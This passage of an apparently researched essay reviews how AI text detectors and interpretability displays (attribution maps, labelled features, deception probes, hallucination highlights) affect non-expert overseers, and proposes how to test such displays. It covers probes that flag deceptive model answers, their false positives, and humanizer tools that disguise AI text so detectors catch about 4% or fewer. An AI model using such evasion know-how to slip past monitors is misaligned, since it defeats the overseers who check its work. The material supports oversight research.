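| Original | 0% | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Refined by AI | 64% | 38% | 80% | 49% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% | 97% | 85% |

The detectors flagged none of the older originals, which predate ChatGPT. Some of the flagged recent originals may have involved AI, but nobody knows how many. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry ones, which Karr and colleagues see as a sign of uneven detection. Greater use of AI by theologians is another plausible explanation, since Pangram flagged none of the older theology abstracts.

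The refined abstracts stand for a student who writes their own text and asks AI to polish it. The comparison isn't exact, because the instructions went beyond correcting grammar and asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes. A score of 0.5 also doesn't necessarily produce the label "AI-generated". Pangram 3.3, the version after the one tested, labels scores from 0.5 to 0.75 "moderately AI-assisted". But the label a teacher sees may depend on the subscription. When Pangram (2025) introduced the assisted categories, free users saw moderately assisted text labelled as AI-generated and lightly assisted text labelled as human.

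Detectors may flag students who try to hide their use of AI less often than those who edit with it openly. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, the two detectors flagged about 4% or fewer. This result may be out of date for Pangram. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, the company reports that Pangram 4 catches almost 99% of text from 13 common humanizers.

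In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) tested the same difficulty on students' essays. They took 916 essays written before ChatGPT and made versions with increasing AI involvement, from corrected grammar to essays generated from the assignment alone. If a school forbade any use of AI, four research detectors separated permitted from forbidden essays fairly well, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.94. If it allowed AI to revise a student's own text, the detectors caught far fewer of the forbidden essays at a 5% false positive rate, and often almost none. These four detectors weren't the commercial products, and most of the generated essays came from two models that are now old.

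Pangram's assisted categories are meant to solve this problem, but Pangram admits that drawing the line between them is "more of an art than a science". The categories also describe a text's wording and can't show where its ideas came from. Karr and colleagues compare a student who develops an argument and has AI refine the language with one who has AI write the whole draft. If both essays come back highlighted throughout, the teacher will need drafts, a revision history or a conversation to tell the two students apart.

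## What the findings mean for interpretability displays given to non-expert overseers

A non-expert overseer is someone who must approve, reject or escalate a case involving an AI system without training in how the system works, such as a teacher reading a detector's report. Researchers are now building displays of what happens inside AI models, some of them for ordinary users. The authorship experiments suggest that non-expert overseers could draw wrong conclusions from accurate displays. Tests on other tasks partly support this, although one found a clear benefit. No published study appears to have tested displays of a model's internal features or probe scores on non-experts who had to approve or reject the model's work.

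### Four kinds of display

Attribution maps apply attribution highlights to any model's input, not just to text given to an AI detector. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) showed people medical abstracts that a classifier had assigned to topics such as mortality. The researchers coloured each sentence more intensely the more strongly it supported the classifier's choice.

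Other displays use labelled internal features. A program called a sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern, and a language model labels each feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a detector that lists the features that most influenced its verdict. Beside each label, the detector shows how much the feature contributed and how often it occurred in human and AI training texts. It also highlights the words that activated each feature.

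A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect something such as deception. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) includes an example in which a probe scores each word of a chatbot's answer to a health question for invented content. Words scoring at least 0.25 have a yellow background, which is stronger for higher scores.

Finally, a tool can highlight passages in an AI system's output or reasoning that a separate checker flags as suspect. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) marked sentences in an AI's answers that the source documents contradicted or did not support.

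### The argument from authorship displays

GLTR's colours accurately show how predictable each word is, but users have to work out for themselves what that predictability implies about authorship. Displays for overseers often also leave them to work out how the information shown bears on the judgement they have to make.

| Display | What it shows | What the overseer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| GLTR's colours | How predictable each word was to GPT-2 | Whether a person wrote the essay |
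| Attribution map | Which sentences raised a classifier's score | Whether the classifier is right |
| Labelled features | Which patterns occurred in the model's activity | Whether to accept its output |
| Deception probe | How closely the activity resembles past examples of deception | Whether this answer is deceptive |

Deception probes show this gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes separated deceptive from honest answers almost perfectly but also partly responded to scenarios that were merely about deception. An overseer who sees a high score on an honest summary of a fraud trial could easily reject the summary. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also reports false positives on honest answers, even in simple situations.

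Base rates matter for these displays as much as they do for essays. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a probe whose threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Suppose an AI system gives 100,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive, and the probe catches 90 of those. It will also flag about 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only about 8% of the flagged answers will be deceptive, so an overseer who rejects them all will reject about 11 honest answers for each deceptive one.

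Displays of labelled features have a problem that GLTR doesn't, because a label is an interpretation and can be wrong. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels and predicted which passages would activate the features. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages, but the researchers had drawn the features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. Longer written accounts of a model's activity can also contain false claims, which Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). An overseer who reasons correctly from a false label or account can therefore still reach a false conclusion.

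The argument has limits, because an overseer may be in a much better position to judge than someone reading a pasted essay. They may have source documents, records of what the system did, or training in the subject, and they may judge hundreds of similar cases and learn how each turned out. They can also often escalate a case, and a signal far too weak to justify an accusation may still warrant further review.

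A probe may also suit the overseer's question better, because researchers can train it on labelled examples of the problem the overseer is looking for, whereas GPT-2's word probabilities were never meant to identify authors. Natarajan and colleagues found that a single general probe improved the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception could improve it by 0.108. The larger gain comes from choosing probes in hindsight, so an overseer would get it only by knowing in advance which type of deception to expect.

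People may use an explanation differently depending on what else they can see. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), explanations based on ranges of input values made people rely more on an AI system, but only if they could see all the inputs. When the researchers hid important inputs, people relied on the AI in most cases whether or not they saw an explanation. By analogy, these results are a reason to test displays used for judging authorship, but only a test can show how a display affects people's judgments in a particular job.

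### Early tests with data scientists and apartment prices

Even specialists can misread interpretability displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's incomes, along with charts of what influenced its predictions. The researchers had planted six problems in the data. For example, they had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four participants noticed this problem. One participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the 11 participants found 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

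Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with scrambled labels, so that the least important factors appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for use as the others did and was no more likely to voice suspicions about it. Everyone in both parts of the study had charts, so although the charts often failed to reveal problems, we can't tell whether people would have found more without them.

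*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw how the formula weighted each factor, while others saw only its prediction. Both groups got the same predictions, so any difference in their answers had to come from the presentation.

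People who saw a formula with just two factors were better at predicting its output, but no more likely to follow it when it was right. When it made large mistakes about unusual apartments, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, people who could see its workings were worse at correcting them than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment's odd features. In line with this, the difference disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

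*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, proposes testing explanations by asking people to predict a model's behaviour with and without the explanations. The apartment experiments show that people can get better at predicting a model's behaviour while getting worse at correcting its mistakes. The review also proposes asking people to find the causes of errors, which is closer to an overseer's job.

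In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues examined whether explanations could reveal that an image model relied on an irrelevant signal in its training data. The methods they tested were ineffective when the user didn't already know which signal to look for. Overseers are often in that position, because they are supposed to catch unexpected faults.

### Highlights and written reasons in later tests

Qu and colleagues found that a display can raise people's confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. They asked 30 people, most of them without a biomedical background, whether a classifier had assigned medical abstracts to the right topic. Half of its choices were wrong. Each person judged 12 abstracts without help and 12 with a display of coloured sentences and the classifier's confidence. Accuracy was 60% without the display and 63% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Average self-rated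 confidence rose from 3.7 to 5.2 out of 7, and people took about 15 seconds longer per abstract.

Some participants used the display to confirm a decision they had already made. That can be a sensible check, but it can also make someone more confident in a wrong answer. A few seem to have misread a confidence of 50% as "somewhat confident", when it meant that the classifier favored neither answer.

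*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared highlights directly with written reasons. Its 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 gave a verdict, highlighted the words it classified as good praise, and wrote a reason. Each participant judged 20 responses in each of five versions of the task, and GPT-4's verdict was right for 80% of the responses. The table averages the published results for tutors and other participants.

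| Help given | Correct overall | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 53% | 24% |
| Verdict | 72% | 71% | 17% |
| Verdict and highlights | 73% | 72% | 15% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 74% | 77% | 14% |
| Verdict, highlights and reasons | 75% | 78% | 12% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the verdict alone. Written reasons made people significantly more likely to accept the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Highlights had no significant effect on acceptance in either case. The average response took about 6 seconds with the verdict alone and between 10 and 13 seconds with either kind of explanation.

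The written reasons seem to help slightly in the table only because the AI was usually right. If it had been wrong half the time and people had made errors at the same rates, they would have been right 62% of the time without help, 56% with the verdict alone and 55% with the verdict and written reasons.

Kamei and colleagues found a clear benefit from highlights. Twelve people answered questions about a fictional company using an AI's answers, many with planted errors. They could open the company's documents at any time. The researchers compared unmarked answers with three displays, each adding to the one before.

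| Display | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Two colours and written explanations | 86.9% |

All three displays were significantly better than none. Participants ranked the version with explanations as the most useful, but it was not measurably better than the two colours alone. They opened the source documents about 9 times per 20 answers with the explanations, compared with 12 times with only the two colours. This difference may be due to chance, but some participants said that explanations saved them effort or let them answer immediately.

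Unlike GLTR's colours, the highlights marked disagreement with the documents, which was almost exactly what people needed to know, and anyone could check a marked sentence by opening the source. The highlights were also unusually accurate. Across the full set of answers, the checker marked all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, so anyone who assumed that an unmarked sentence was sound was correct.

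In a later round, the researchers deliberately gave half of the answers wrong highlights. People answered 79% of the questions correctly when the highlights were wrong and 90% when they were correct. The 79% is close to the accuracy in the main experiment without highlights, which suggests that bad highlights can cancel the benefit of highlighting. However, the two sets contained different answers, and one set may have been harder.

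### Ordinary users and models' internals

Non-experts have tried displays of models' internals in at least two recent experiments, but neither asked them to act as overseers. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Roughly half saw a circular chart of the personality their instructions would produce. It showed scores for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, calculated from the model's internal activity.

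People rated the chart's helpfulness at 6.0 out of 7. But they revised their instructions no more often than the group without it, their chatbots had similar personalities to that group's, and they felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They trusted their chatbot more at the end, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 5.1. This difference could be due to chance, because it was the only significant result among ten questionnaire comparisons and the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups.

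If the chart did raise trust, that trust may have been misplaced. Its scores tracked the requested level of empathy or formality well but were much worse for a chatbot's tendency to make things up, one of the traits that matter most for safety. One participant used the chart as its designers hoped, noticing that it showed a low priority for honesty despite the participant's instructions. The chatbot then gave that participant false information. The experiment didn't measure how often people caught problems like this.

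Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested *PatchLens*, a tool that shows which word a model favours at each stage of its processing and lets users copy an internal state from one prompt to another to see what changes. After using it, 32 non-experts averaged 7.4 correct answers to 13 questions about language models, while 29 people who used an existing tutorial on model architecture averaged 8.7, a difference that was not significant. The PatchLens users nonetheless rated their understanding slightly higher (3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3). One of their weakest subjects was the difference between a model being confident and being correct, which an overseer would particularly need to understand.

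Other studies of internal features have used specialists or asked people only to interpret the features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people needed 25 minutes on average to work out and apply the meaning of two features of an image model. An overseer with a queue of cases could not check feature labels this way. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) piloted its tool with five doctoral students who already knew the technique. Lincroft and colleagues observe that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability tools comes from studies of other kinds of explanation, such as attribution maps.

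### A test before overseers depend on a display

Suppose an insurance company's staff approve or reject customer letters drafted by an AI system, and the company is considering a display that highlights suspect sentences. It should first test the display on drafts with known faults, either identified by experts or planted by the company. Otherwise, it might mistake staff satisfaction, or agreement with the AI, for good decisions. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the test should include both. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a similar concern about testing tools on models trained to hide a particular behaviour: the tools may reveal that behaviour but not work on behaviour that arises naturally.

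The display should be wrong in many of the test cases, with some faulty drafts left unhighlighted and some sound drafts highlighted. If it is right in every case, a company can't tell whether its staff are using judgement or just following the highlights. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two candidate answers made them much more accurate on questions the AI had answered correctly, but not meaningfully more accurate on the rest. An average over mostly easy questions would have hidden this difference.

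The company also has to report how many faulty drafts staff approve and how many sound drafts they reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise argues that tests of people working with AI must measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. A single accuracy figure can make greater suspicion look like greater skill, so the lack of error rates in the GLTR study is an important omission.

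With both rates, the company can work out what the display would do at its real base rate. Let e be the share of drafts that are faulty, c the share of faulty drafts that staff catch, and r the share of sound drafts that they reject. Then

accuracy = e × c + (1 − e) × (1 − r)

Suppose the display raises c, the share of faulty drafts that staff catch, from 60% to 80%, and r, the share of sound drafts they reject, from 5% to 10%. If half the test drafts are faulty, accuracy rises from 77.5% to 85%. If only 2% of real drafts are faulty, accuracy falls from about 94% to 90%. For every 1,000 real drafts, staff would catch 4 more faulty ones and reject 49 more sound ones, so the display could still be worth having if approving a faulty letter costs the company more than about 12 times as much as rejecting a sound one. A company that tests the display at an artificial base rate and skips this calculation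 could make the wrong choice.

Testing only at the real base rate, however, requires many drafts. To reliably detect an increase in c from 50% to 60%, a study needs about 385 faulty drafts in each group. If 5% of drafts are faulty, each group needs 7,700 drafts in total, and more if each person judges many of them. A practical compromise is to measure both error rates on a set with many faults, then run a smaller trial at the real rate. The second trial is necessary because people who rarely see a fault may stop looking carefully.

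Two comparison groups would show where any benefit comes from. One would get the same training and drafts but no display. Without this group, the company might credit the display with improvements that came from practice or a tutorial. The other would see the same number of highlights in random places. If this group did as well as people who saw the real highlights, the benefit would come from reading more slowly or following the AI more often, not from the information in the highlights. Lai and Tan's random heatmap showed that this is a realistic possibility. Random highlights might also draw attention away from faults that people would otherwise have noticed, so the second group could help reveal harm too.

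Staff should also rate their confidence in every decision before they learn the answer. A display that leaves accuracy unchanged can still do harm if it makes people surer of their mistakes, because they will be less likely to escalate the cases they get wrong. The display in Qu's experiment would have seemed to do almost nothing if only accuracy had been measured. Escalation should count as a separate outcome, since sending every case to a colleague would prevent mistakes without saving any work.

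None of the experiments above meets all these conditions. Chen and colleagues came close. They used known answers and an AI that was wrong at a plausible rate, reported both error rates, and included judgements made with no help and others made with only a verdict. They did not include random highlights or ask people how confident they were.

### Reference examples and calibrated scores

Reference examples could show overseers what is normal. An overseer can learn little from a feature label like "formal closing phrase" without knowing how often the feature occurs in both acceptable and faulty letters. The card that shows a feature's counts in human and AI texts gives a similar comparison, but its usefulness to non-experts is unknown. In the authorship experiments, people who were shown similar passages did only slightly better than chance at checking verdicts.

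The evidence is somewhat better for showing people material they can check. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, found that explanations built around extracts from the evidence did not make people accept wrong advice more often than no explanation did. It also warns that someone could still mislead people by choosing extracts selectively. Kamei's participants had the full documents, which offers some protection against this.

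A calibrated score would replace the highlights with a probability, such as "8% of drafts with this score turn out to be faulty". The overseer could then see how likely a draft is to be faulty without judging a pattern of colours by eye, and the probability can take the base rate into account. The 2025 review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* covers the largest relevant experiment, which Bansal and colleagues ran in 2021 with over 1,500 participants. It reports that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even wrong ones, and did not significantly improve performance over showing only the AI's confidence. The same review describes a 72-person study in which people's trust followed the AI's confidence scores, but their decisions did not become more accurate.

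A score may therefore be no worse than an explanation and is quicker to read, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions. Its wording matters, as the misreadings of 50% in Qu's study suggest. A company would also need to recalibrate the score whenever the AI system or the mix of cases changed, because the actual risk could rise from 8% to 30% while the display stayed the same.

### Training and specialist readers

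Training with feedback helped people in the Czech authorship experiment, but not those who judged hotel reviews with an AI's advice. In the first apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the real prices of ten apartments before the test, but people who saw the formula's workings still had more trouble correcting its mistakes about unusual apartments than people who didn't.

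That failure suggests that training should include rare faults, since people can learn from feedback on ordinary cases that the system is reliable without learning when it isn't. Warning people about an unusual case also helped in the apartment experiments and is easier than providing a course, but a system can warn them only about the kinds of unusual cases it can detect.

Specialists could read the display and give the overseer a conclusion. Kaur's results show that technical training alone is not enough, although more experienced data scientists were less easily misled. In Chen's experiment, the trained tutors, who knew the subject, were less likely than others to accept the AI's wrong advice, but they rejected correct advice more often and were less accurate overall. An organisation should therefore choose specialists by testing them on cases with known answers. The writers and editors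 who identified AI articles so well had passed such a test.

An AI system could also read the display for the overseer, but the overseer would then have to judge the system's explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model made users feel that they understood charts of an AI's decisions better, and made them trust the AI more. These are ratings of people's impressions, and the results for written reasons in Chen's study show why such ratings aren't enough. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a better measure for automated monitors, which is how much a monitor improves when it is also given a probe's scores. A company could test specialists in the same way, by having them judge some cases with the display and comparable cases without it. If the display doesn't help them, there is little reason to expect it to help an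 overseer without their training.
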